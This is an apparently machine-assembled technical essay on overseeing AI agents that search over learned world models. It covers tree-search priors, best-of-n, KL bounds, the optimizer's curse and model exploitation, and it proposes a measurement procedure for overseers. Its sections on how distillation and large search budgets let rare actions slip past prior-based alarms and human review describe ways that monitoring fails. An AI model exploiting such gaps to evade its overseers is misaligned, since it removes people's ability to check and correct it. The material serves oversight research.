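# Overseeing AI agents that search over learned world models

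## How an agent that searches over a world model chooses its actions

An AI agent is a program that acts in pursuit of a goal, for example by steering a robot arm, clicking through a website or playing a move in a game. In many agents, a neural network takes the current situation as input and outputs an action without looking ahead. The action mostly resembles the behaviour the network learned in training. Other agents search, which means that before acting they predict what each of many possible actions would lead to, compare the predictions, and take the action whose predicted result scores best. If the agent learned to make those predictions from data, the predictor is called a world model.

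Search often makes agents stronger, but it also changes the job of the overseer, the person, with or without tools, who can approve, stop or correct what the agent does. An agent that repeats trained behaviour mostly does things its overseers have already seen, while one that searches may choose an action that its training alone would almost never have produced. The famous example is Move 37 by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake.

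Game programs have searched for decades, using rules that fix exactly what each move does. Much current work is moving towards agents that search over a learned model, and so must rely on learned predictions of what their actions will do. Demis Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, expects world models, combined with AlphaGo's search and planning and with specialised tools, to prove critical for artificial general intelligence. In robotics, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, built a planner that composes long plans from short recorded segments, and report a 38.5% improvement over leading policies and diffusion-based planners. They present the planner's ability to go beyond the kinds of behaviour in its training data as a merit, but this ability also makes it difficult to oversee.

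### A robot, a door and a gap

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel from one room into the next. The wall between the rooms has a door at its left end and a narrow gap at its right end, behind a cabinet. People drove the robot by remote control for some weeks, nearly always through the door, and engineers then trained a network to imitate the drivers.

That network is the robot's policy, a rule that gives a probability to each action in a situation. Suppose it gives 95% to heading for the door and 5% to heading for the gap. These probabilities, assigned before any search, are the actions' priors. Heading for the gap is a low-prior action, one that the policy alone would rarely choose. This policy imitates humans, but others come from self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns from the results. A high prior in a self-play policy is not evidence of what a person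 would do.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) distinguishes a policy, which maps states to actions, from a world model, which maps a state and an action to the next state. Given the action "head for the gap", the robot's world model predicts where the robot will be a few seconds later. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on the term, which researchers apply to renderers that generate pictures, planners that propose actions, and simulators that predict changes of state, which are the kind an agent needs for search.

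The remaining two parts are the value estimate and the planner. The value estimate is the agent's estimate of how good a position or an action will be, such as the chance of delivering the parcel on time. The planner is the search procedure, which feeds candidate actions or sequences of actions to the world model and compares the predicted results. Planners differ in how they get their candidates, and that difference matters a great deal for oversight.

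### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, the method used in AlphaGo, builds a tree of possible futures through repeated passes called simulations. In each simulation, the planner starts from the present position and moves down the tree, using a fixed rule to pick an action at each position. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position, and the policy supplies priors for the actions available there. The planner then obtains a value estimate for the new position and uses it to update the running average for each action along the path.

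Silver, Huang and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, give the rule for picking. In each position, take the action with the highest

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average value of the simulations that have so far passed through this action.
- P is the action's prior.
- N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, counting all its actions.
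- n is the number of those simulations that took this action.
- c is a constant that the designers choose. A larger c gives the prior more weight against the value.

The term after the plus sign is an exploration bonus. It starts in proportion to the action's prior and shrinks as the planner tries the action. While the planner tries other actions instead, the bonus slowly grows, because N rises and n stays the same. The rule therefore favours actions with a high prior early in the search and actions that have scored well later. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the action with the most visits rather than the one with the highest Q, because visit counts are less sensitive to outliers.

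In an invented example for the robot, c is 1, values run from 0 to 1, and each untried action starts at Q = 0. Every simulation through the door returns 0.6, and every simulation through the gap returns 0.9. At first the planner sends every simulation through the door. The gap's score consists only of its bonus, 0.05 · √N, which overtakes the door's score after about 180 simulations. The planner then tries the gap, gets 0.9, and sends all remaining simulations through it. If the search stops at 50 simulations, the planner never tries the gap and the robot uses the door. If it runs for 800, the planner visits the gap about 620 times and the door about 180 times, and the robot heads for the gap.

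Both budgets are realistic. The program MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). If the prior were 1% instead of 5%, the robot's planner would not try the gap until after about 3,800 simulations. A low prior keeps the planner from trying unusual actions early, but more computation can overcome this even if the policy, the world model and the goal stay the same.

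Designers also choose how widely the prior spreads the search across possible moves. AlphaGo's team could use a policy that imitated human experts or a stronger one that had improved through self-play. The human-imitating policy worked better inside the search, and the team guessed this was because humans consider a diverse set of promising moves, while the stronger policy concentrates on a single best one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which learned its prior from self-play alone. During training, its designers added random noise to the priors in the current position, which gave neglected moves a better chance of being explored.

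### The cross-entropy method

Tree search suits a choice among separate moves. A robot's movements vary continuously, so robot planners often use the cross-entropy method, which searches over whole sequences of actions. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, give the procedure for a robot that has a picture of its goal:

1. Draw a batch of random action sequences from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.
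2. Run each sequence through the world model and measure how far the predicted final state lies from the goal.
3. Keep the few sequences that end closest, and shift the distribution to match their average and spread.
4. Draw a new batch from the shifted distribution and repeat for a set number of rounds.
5. Carry out the first action or first few actions, observe what actually happened, and plan again from there.

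One of their test environments is similar to the robot at the door. It has two rooms separated by a wall with a door in it, and the goal is on the far side. They trained the world model on 1,920 recorded runs of random movement, each 50 steps long. The agent reached the goal in 74% of trials when it carried out a whole plan without correction, and in 96% when it replanned along the way. The purposeful behaviour came from the planner, since the training runs were random and nobody had demonstrated going through the door on purpose.

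*V-JEPA 2-AC*, a world model for a real robot arm, uses the same method at a larger scale. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the planner samples 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds, making 8,000 predictions per action, which takes 16 seconds. In two laboratories absent from the training data, the arm picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 80% of trials, while a model that imitated recorded demonstrations succeeded in 15%. These figures are rough because there were only ten trials per laboratory, but the gap is wide enough to explain the appeal of planning.

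Neither system has a policy. The search in *V-JEPA 2-AC* starts from a distribution centred on not moving, and nothing in the procedure makes the plan resemble what a person would do. There is also no prior to check afterwards, so an overseer needs another way to judge whether an action was unusual. The designers capped each movement at about 13 centimetres because larger ones were too far from the model's training data.

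### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest search, best-of-n sampling, draws n candidates from the policy, scores each one, and keeps the best. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling once from the policy. Best-of-n is a common way to improve language models' answers without retraining them. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference model that generates the candidates and a separate scoring function, such as a second language model acting as judge, that selects the best one.

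Suppose the delivery robot samples routes this way and its scoring function always ranks the gap highest. The robot takes the gap whenever at least one of its n samples contains it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ. This probability is 5% for one sample, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. More sampling therefore makes a rare action the usual one without changing the policy. Only actions with a prior of exactly zero can never be sampled.

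Many language agents add a world model to best-of-n, although the scoring function can judge candidates directly without one. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a shared pattern in which the agent proposes several actions, a world model predicts the immediate consequence of each, and a scoring rule picks among the predictions. WebDreamer, one of the systems in the survey, prompts a language model to simulate the result of each candidate action on a web page. Its performance degrades as it looks further ahead. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) extends the idea to sequences of calls to software tools. The agent tries calls against simulated responses and revises its plan before it uses the real tools. *Seer* (2026) likewise has small agents that do research online compare candidates before using real tools.

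Simulated outcomes can also make an agent more careful. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), a judge model reviews the predicted result of each candidate action. If the judge finds a candidate inadequate, the agent receives the judge's reasons and proposes new actions before acting on the live page. Lookahead can make an agent more cautious or bolder, depending on what the scoring rewards and whether the predictions are right.

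### Exact rules, learned models and training in imagination

The same planner poses different problems depending on where its predictions come from and when the optimisation happens. The main systems divide as follows.

| System | Predicts the effect of an action by | Policy | Optimisation happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | exact rules | imitates human experts | at each move |
| AlphaZero | exact rules | learned from self-play | at each move |
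| MuZero | learned model | learned from the program's own play | at each move |
| DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC | learned model | none | at each step |
| Dreamer 4 | learned model | imitates recorded play, then improves inside the model | before deployment |

AlphaGo and AlphaZero search with exact rules and a learned evaluation. The position they compute after each move is always correct, and only their estimate of how good that position is can be wrong. Go and chess engines provide by far the longest record of machines choosing surprising actions. That record contains many evaluation errors, but no case of an engine like these wrongly predicting the position after a move.

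Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that AlphaZero's search relied on the rules of the game to work out the next position, exclude illegal moves, and recognise the end of the game. MuZero uses a learned network for all three and consults the real list of legal moves only for the position actually on the board. Deeper in the tree, only the network's learned tendency not to suggest illegal moves keeps them out, and the search can continue past the end of a game. MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero's superhuman play. Its internal states need not correspond to real board positions, because they only have to yield good predictions of reward, value and policy. A person who inspects the search therefore finds lists of numbers where AlphaZero would have had board positions. Language agents that simulate web pages in words are easier to read, but their predictions also come from a learned model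 and can be wrong.

Dreamer 4 is optimised before it acts in the real environment. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes how a world model was first trained on recorded play of the video game Minecraft, and a policy was then trained to imitate the recorded actions. Reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) then improved the policy on episodes that the world model generated. This last stage was intended to take the policy beyond the behaviour in the dataset, while a penalty limited how far it drifted from the imitating policy. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded data, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The Qwen Team similarly uses its language world model as a practice environment for agents that work with terminals, websites and phones.

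This arrangement helps an overseer because the finished policy acts without further search, so people can sample its behaviour before release and see what the optimisation produced. A planner that runs at the moment of action optimises again in every new situation, including those that no tester thought of. The line between the two is blurred, though, because AlphaZero and MuZero both train their policies to reproduce the actions that search selected, a step known as distillation. An action that only a long search could find at first may have a high prior after distillation, so a high prior no longer means that a person has ever looked at the action.

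### What human review covers

People usually come to trust an agent through demonstrations, sampled outputs and test runs. These show how the agent behaved in particular cases, and they quickly become less informative as new cases differ from those.

Demonstrations show only what the demonstrators did. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) points out that the usual training data for web agents contains only the action taken along a single path, not what the alternatives would have led to. Similarly, the delivery robot's drivers left hours of footage of the door and almost none of the gap.

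If reviewers read a thousand responses sampled from a language model's policy and the developers then switch on best-of-n, users receive a different selection of responses from the one the reviewers approved. Schweisthal and colleagues describe how, as n grows, best-of-n increasingly selects high-scoring responses that are rare under the reference model, which are the ones logged data represents worst.

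Test runs are better evidence because they can include the planner, but they cover only the situations and the amount of search that were tested. In the worked example, a team that tested the robot with 50 simulations per decision would have seen it use the door every time. If the team then shipped it with 800 simulations per decision, the robot would first go through the gap after it had reached a customer.

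The world model often learned from the same behaviour that reviewers have seen, so it is often inaccurate for the actions they haven't checked. Zhou, Pan and colleagues note that a world model trained alongside a policy is accurate only in the region that policy covered. Wang, Chou and colleagues warn visitors to the online demonstration of *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* that the simulated cloth will look strange if they push the robot arms outside the region covered by the training data. A planner that chooses unfamiliar actions can therefore leave both the region where people have checked the agent and the region where its predictions are reliable in a single step.

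Three things can now go wrong that this review would not have shown. The gap may be narrower than the world model predicts, and the robot gets stuck. The gap may be wide enough but lead past a patient's bed, which nobody thought to rule out when they set the goal as fast delivery. Or the gap may be a better route that the drivers never considered, and an overseer who blocks it because it is unfamiliar loses the benefit of the search. In all three cases, the planner outputs an unusual action with a high value estimate at the moment of decision.

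## Measuring how far search moves an agent from behaviour people have reviewed

Planning produces a low-prior action when the planner tries it at least once and its value estimate exceeds that of the familiar action by enough to outweigh the prior. Both conditions become easier to meet as the planner runs more simulations. An overseer who knows the priors, the value estimates and the search budget can therefore estimate when the planner will switch to an unusual action.

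### How tree search trades value against the prior

AlphaZero's rule for picking actions inside the tree seems to have come from experiment rather than from theory. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, later worked out what it does. Call the share of simulations that each action receives in the current position the search policy. As the search runs, the search policy approximates the one that maximises

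expected value − λ · KL(prior, search policy)

The expected value is the average of the actions' value estimates, weighted by the search policy. The second term contains a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it, take the logarithm of each action's prior divided by its share in the search policy, then average these logarithms with the priors as weights. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical. The factor λ sets the price of moving away from the prior:

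λ = c · √N / (|A| + N)

N is the number of simulations, |A| is the number of available actions, and c is the same constant as in the selection rule. For large N, λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a hundred times as many simulations make the penalty for a given departure from the prior about ten times smaller.

The search policy that solves this trade-off gives each action the probability

λ · P / (α − q)

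where P is the action's prior, q is its value estimate, and α is the one number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give α a simple meaning. Under the selection rule, the scores of all the actions drift together as the search runs. The solution is the point at which they are equal, and α is the score they share.

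Visit counts follow this solution closely. Grill and colleagues show that if the solution stays fixed during the search, each action's share of visits differs from it by at most (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N), which is under one percentage point for two actions and 100 simulations. Other selection rules behave similarly. In *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Weichart (2025) gives a rule with a different measure of divergence and λ = c · √(log N / (|A| + N)). Under this rule, the prior's influence also weakens with more simulations, but more slowly.

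### A move with a prior of one in 10,000

Suppose a position offers two moves and c is 1. The familiar move has a prior of 0.9999 and a value of 0.50. The rare move has a prior of 0.0001 and a value of 0.60. The formula gives these shares:

| Simulations | λ | Rare move's share of the search policy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.185 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 0.098 | 2.4% |
| 800 | 0.035 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 90% |

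The rare move's share of the search policy starts to rise when λ falls below the difference in value between the moves, which is 0.1 here. This happens at about 100 simulations. Well beyond that point, the share is close to 1 − λ/0.1, which does not depend on the prior. A move with a prior of one in a million would also have about 90% of the search policy at 10,000 simulations.

The prior gives so little protection because KL(prior, search policy) is weighted by the prior's probabilities. It penalises the search heavily for neglecting moves that the policy favours, but only lightly for adopting a move that the policy almost never plays. At 10,000 simulations this divergence is 2.3. Multiplied by λ, that gives a penalty of 0.023, while switching to the rare move gains 0.09 in expected value. The reverse divergence, KL(search policy, prior), is weighted by the search policy's probabilities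 and equals 8.0. An overseer who wants to notice rare actions should log this second divergence, because it is large when the search favours something the policy would rarely do.

### How long the planner takes to find the move

The table assumes that the planner has both values from the start. A real planner gets the rare move's value only by visiting that move, and until then it uses a placeholder the designers chose. If the placeholder is 0.50, the same as the familiar move's value, the planner first visits the rare move after about 10,000 simulations. If it is 0.40, the first visit comes after about a million.

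Many programs use such a lower placeholder. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a Go program that learned from self-play and scores unvisited moves below the value of the current position. The reduction grows to 0.2 as the search covers more of the prior. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess program with a similar reduction, and Grill and colleagues start new actions at the lowest value found anywhere in the tree. An overseer who knows the prior and the number of simulations but not this setting could misjudge the first visit by a factor of a hundred.

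If the placeholder is 0.50 and the first visit returns 0.60, the planner sends every further simulation through the rare move, which becomes the most visited at about 20,000 simulations. A program that plays its most visited move would switch to it only then, much later than the table suggests.

Several design choices bring the switch forward:

- **Noise.** KataGo adds random noise to the priors during training, as AlphaZero does, with a weight of one quarter. Wu noticed that a good move could still disappear after one bad evaluation, so KataGo forces a minimum number of further simulations on any move it has tried.
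- **Random selection inside the tree.** Grill and colleagues tested a variant that draws actions at random from the formula's solution instead of always taking the highest score. If both moves start at the same value, each simulation has a one in 10,000 chance of trying the rare one, and a search of 800 simulations has about an 8% chance.
- **Computing the policy directly from the values.** Frankston and Howard distribute simulations in proportion to the prior, then apply the formula to the resulting values. With 10,000 simulations, the rare move receives one on average. If that single evaluation returns 0.60, the formula gives the move about 90% of the final policy.

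This last method can choose an action from a single value estimate, whereas AlphaZero would have run roughly 10,000 simulations through the same move before playing it. An overseer therefore needs to know how many simulations support an action as well as how unusual the action is.

How the planner gets its candidates can matter more than any of these settings. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) adapted MuZero to tasks with too many actions to list by planning over a small sample of them. If a planner draws 20 candidates from its policy, an action to which the policy gives a one-in-10,000 probability has a 0.2% chance of being among them. If it isn't, the planner cannot select it, however many simulations it runs. By contrast, TD-MPC2, a planner for simulated robots, adds a large number of random candidates to its policy's proposals,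 so a low prior does little to stop it from choosing an action. *Dream-MPC* (2026) notes that these random candidates help TD-MPC2 explore regions that training had not covered.

### Why better performance is a poor measure of movement

It would be convenient to infer the movement from the improvement that search brings. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, prove a result of this kind for planners like TD-MPC2. If the planner earns more reward than the policy alone, then in at least one situation the two must differ by at least

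(1 − γ)² / (2 · R) · (difference in total reward)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and R is the largest reward possible in one step. The difference between the policies is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of actions.

The guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, total reward cannot exceed 100. If search adds 20, the theorem guarantees a difference of at least 0.001 in some situation. An improvement therefore proves that search changed the agent's behaviour somewhere, but gives little information about the size of the change.

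Braun measured the strength of the same self-play chess network at five search budgets, using the Elo scale that chess players use. It reached 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. Half of the gain came from the first 100 simulations, when the planner would seldom visit very rare moves. The last hundredfold increase added only 326 points, but in this range the planner begins to reach moves with priors near one in 10,000. An overseer who saw strength level off might wrongly conclude that behaviour had settled too.

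### What reviewers see and what search sees

Someone who reads 1,000 actions sampled from the policy has about a 10% chance of seeing an action that the policy chooses with a probability of one in 10,000. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read about 30,000. A best-of-n planner that draws 10,000 candidates from the policy has a 63% chance of including that action, and if its scoring function ranks the action highest, the agent takes it whenever it is included.

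Ordinary deployment creates a similar gap even without search. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluations use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If query i produces some behaviour with probability pᵢ, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). With enough queries, this chance can approach 1 even when every pᵢ is tiny.

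Instead of waiting for the behaviour to appear, they estimate how likely each test query is to produce it, then extrapolate from how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. An overseer can learn far more from a thousand test cases this way than by counting failures.

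The method assumes that the test queries resemble those in deployment, and the probabilities have to describe the system people will use, including any search. Search can make the forecast take much more computation, because we can calculate a language model's probability of a given answer directly but have to run the search to find out a search policy.

### The best-of-n bound

For best-of-n there is a simple formula for how far selection can move the agent. The KL divergence from the selected outputs to the original policy is at most

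log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. This gives 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n becomes, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

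The same effect occurs with the delivery robot. When best-of-50 raises the gap's probability from 5% to 92%, the true divergence is 2.5, against a bound of 2.9. The true divergence can never exceed log 20, about 3.0. The bound is nearly exact when every possible output is so unlikely that n draws will almost never repeat one. Long texts often meet this condition, but a choice among a few robot routes does not.

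The bound also depends on the direction of the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n when the divergence is weighted by the original policy's probabilities. For n = 100, this is 94, compared with 3.6 in the other direction, so a reported divergence means little unless its direction is stated.

Even when the formula is exact, it leaves out most of what an overseer wants to know. It depends only on n, so it gives the same number whether the scoring function rewards short answers or deceptive ones. It is also an average, so it can hide rare events. If search leaves 999 out of 1,000 decisions unchanged but makes a one-in-10,000 action almost certain in the remaining one, the average divergence is about 0.009, which looks negligible.

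A limit on how much any single action's probability can rise is more useful. Best-of-n multiplies an action's probability by at most n, because an action with probability p appears among n samples with a probability of at most n · p. Best-of-100 can therefore raise an action's probability from 0.01% to at most 1%, even if the scoring function always ranks it highest. Tree search has no such limit. In the two-move example, 800 simulations multiplied the rare move's probability by more than 6,000 once its value was known.

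### What a learned model adds to the picture

The calculations so far treat the value estimates as given, but a learned world model is often inaccurate for unfamiliar actions. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and the Atari game Breakout. The study ranked sequences of four to eight actions by how likely the trained agent was to take them, then compared the reward MuZero's model predicted for each sequence with the reward the sequence earned. In all three tasks, the error was larger for less likely sequences.

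He and colleagues then replaced the prior with a uniform one, so that the planner could search freely. To isolate the world model, they also replaced the learned value estimates with simulated play inside the model. Free search worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior restored, planning improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the true rules did. It never beat the policy in Breakout. They conclude that the prior both speeds up the search and keeps the planner where the model is more accurate.

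This limits how much planning can improve the agent, but it does not limit how strangely the agent can behave. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues measured the divergence between the prior and the visit counts, and free search produced both a larger divergence and larger errors. A planner with a weak model can still choose very unusual actions, with a worse chance that they are good ones. (The next section explains why the action that a search selects tends to be overrated.)

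The problem remains even when predictions are exact. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) gave trained MuZero agents a perfect simulator and a breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of its prior, and performance collapsed. They attribute this to the learned value estimates, which are less reliable for actions the policy rarely takes. A low prior therefore suggests that the agent's value estimates may be unreliable, as well as that people may not have seen the action.

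### How distillation hides the movement

Hamrick and colleagues also tested when planning contributes most by comparing versions of MuZero on eight tasks. They used a scale from 0% for an untrained policy to 100% for the full program. A version that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7%. Using full search during training, both to choose actions and to produce targets for the policy, raised this to 90.3%, even though the finished agent acted without search. Letting the finished agent search as well made up the rest. In a separate comparison, searching before acting improved results by 7.4 percentage points over no search, but 625 simulations per decision did slightly worse than the much smaller standard budgets.

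In most of these tasks, then, the policy had already learned what search had found. The exceptions were Acrobot, a simulated swinging arm, and Go on a small board, and Braun's chess results show how much search can still add in a hard game. But an overseer who compares the agent with and without search sees only what search adds to the current policy, and misses the earlier changes from search that distillation has already trained into it.

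The two-move example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the agent runs only 100 simulations per decision, knows both values, and after each round trains its policy to match the search policy exactly. The rare move's prior rises from 0.01% to 2.4% after the first round, then to 16%, 41% and 64% after the next three. An alarm that fires when the agent takes an action with a prior below 1% could fire only in the first round, when the agent chooses the move about once in 42 decisions. By the fourth round the move is the agent's most likely choice, but its prior is too high to trigger the alarm.

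Real training is slower and less exact, but some systems concentrate it on such cases. Braun's chess program trains more often on positions where search substantially changed the network's move probabilities, because the network can learn the most from them. It also starts about half of its practice games from archived positions that still have promising alternatives to explore. The positions where search substantially changed the probabilities are also the ones most worth saving for an overseer, and a program like this already computes the score needed to find them.

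### A measuring procedure

The following steps measure the movement with quantities that most planners already compute.

1. **Freeze a reference policy.** Use a copy of the policy whose outputs people reviewed, and keep it unchanged while training continues. If people reviewed demonstrations instead, train a policy to imitate them. This also works for planners that have no policy of their own. Record whose behaviour it imitates, because the group may be small. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* describes a policy trained on 569,537 human games, and twenty players took part in 46% of them.

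2. **Run the same situations at several search budgets.** Include no search, the budget planned for deployment, and ten and a hundred times that budget. Keep the noise and the placeholder for unvisited actions as they will be in use. Take situations from real operation as well as from the original tests, since a series of ordinary actions can lead somewhere new.

3. **Log each decision.** Record the chosen action's probability under the frozen reference and under the current policy. If the first is low and the second is high, training has made a formerly rare action routine. Also record KL(search policy, reference), the number of simulations behind the action, and its value estimate next to that of the reference policy's favourite action.

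4. **Score whole plans as well as single actions.** Ten actions with a probability of 30% each form a sequence with a probability of about six in a million. Since almost every long sequence is improbable, compare the plan with other sequences from the same situation, as He and colleagues did, instead of using a fixed cut-off.

5. **Set the alarm by the amount of review.** For single actions, a sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance of containing an action only if its probability is at least 0.3%. A team that reviewed 1,000 actions in one kind of situation should therefore count anything below 0.3% under the frozen reference as unreviewed, and report how often the agent takes such actions at each search budget.

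## Why the action a search selects tends to be overrated

When a planner chooses an unusual action, its value estimate for that action tends to be too high, even if its estimates are right on average. The planner picks the action with the highest estimate, and an estimate can be the highest because the action is good or because the estimate is too high by chance.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which studies how organisations choose among projects and investments. Their simplest example has three options, each worth zero. The estimates are unbiased, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who takes it at face value overrates the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

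### How the overrating grows with the search

With ten equally good options, the winner's estimate is on average 1.5 standard deviations too high. With 100 options the figure is 2.5, and with 1,000 it is 3.2. Suppose the delivery robot compares 1,000 routes that all have a 60% chance of delivering on time, and its predictions have a standard error of 5 percentage points. On average, the winning route will appear to have a 76% chance. An overseer who approves any route above 75% would usually approve it.

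Errors that all the candidates share don't affect which one the search selects. If the world model overrates every route by ten points, the ranking stays the same. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* that between 35% and 83% of the variance in their models' cost errors came from errors that were constant across the candidates in a given situation. A model's average prediction error is therefore a poor measure of how badly a planner will choose with it.

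The overrating shrinks when the options really do differ in value. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their own figures shows that, for three options, it falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that equal options are the worst case, but some planners create near-ties. The cross-entropy method keeps redrawing its candidates around the best ones so far, so its last batch is mostly plans that are about equally good.

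When the true values vary too, there is a simple formula for how much of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply it to language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small test. If the true values have standard deviation s and the errors that candidates don't share have standard deviation e, the error's share of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate is

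e² / (s² + e²)

If s and e are equal, half of the lead is error. The best of 100 options then looks 3.5 standard deviations better than average but is really about 1.8 better. Search has still helped, but perfect estimates would have found an option 2.5 better. Hu and Tang found that with 16 test questions, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the model and task.

The formula assumes equally large errors for every option, but a learned world model usually has larger errors for unfamiliar actions, as He and colleagues found with MuZero. This makes the planner more likely to choose unfamiliar actions. Suppose the robot compares ten familiar routes, each with a 60% chance of success, with ten unfamiliar routes, each with a 50% chance. The model's estimates have a standard error of 2 points for the familiar routes and 10 points for the unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar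 route ranks first about 63% of the time, although all the unfamiliar routes are worse. If the planner considers 100 unfamiliar routes instead of ten, this rises to more than 99.9%.

### Rare, very large errors

Errors that follow a bell curve cause relatively little overrating, because extreme errors are so rare that even a long search finds few. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) gives the largest possible overrating for independent errors that all follow the same distribution, whatever its shape. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the overrating can reach 2.1 for 10 options, 7.0 for 100 and 22 for 1,000.

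Suppose a world model predicts the value of 999 actions in 1,000 correctly and overrates the remaining one by 10, perhaps because it never learned that robots cannot drive through cabinets. The actions' true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Actions compared | Chance that the winner is a mispredicted action | Winner's average predicted value | Winner's average true value |
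|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 11.5 | 1.5 |

The planner that compares 10,000 actions gets no better real results than the one that compares ten, but it predicts a result seven times as good. A standard accuracy test would hardly detect the problem, because the standard deviation of these errors is only 0.3.

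In this example, a still larger search would slowly improve again by finding the best of the mispredicted actions. That recovery need not happen if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models selection as accepting only options whose estimate exceeds a threshold. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the accepted options back to its level without selection. If the errors are light-tailed, as in a bell curve, and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without limit.

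Both results assume that an option's error is independent of its true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is often false in practice. They tested two reward models, which score text for training language models, and the scores looked light-tailed. Capping the estimates also rules out unlimited errors. For instance, a predicted chance of delivery cannot exceed 100%, but a hopeless route predicted at 100% would still rank first.

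### When the world model ranks policies in the wrong order

Researchers speak of model exploitation when an agent chooses an action because its world model wrongly predicts a good result. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition that compares whole policies. Let J_real(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns in reality, and J_model(π) the total that the world model predicts. The model is exploitable if the available policies include two, π and π′, for which

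J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

In words, π is better, but the model predicts that π′ is. The definition concerns only the order, so a model with large errors is safe if it ranks every pair correctly, and even tiny errors can make a model unsafe if they reverse the order of a pair.

The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains some policy and all slight variations of its action probabilities. On such a set, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does or predicts the same value for all of them. The result still holds if the agent is restricted to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always take the same action in a given situation.

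If a world model misjudges how two changes trade off against each other, some mixture of them will look like an improvement but be a loss. For example, suppose each percentage point of probability that the robot's policy moves to the gap loses 2 units of value, and each point it moves to driving faster gains 3. The model predicts a loss of 1 and a gain of 3, so it gets the direction of both changes right. But if the policy moves two points to the gap and one to driving faster, the model predicts a gain of 1 (3 − 2), while the robot actually loses 1 (3 − 4).

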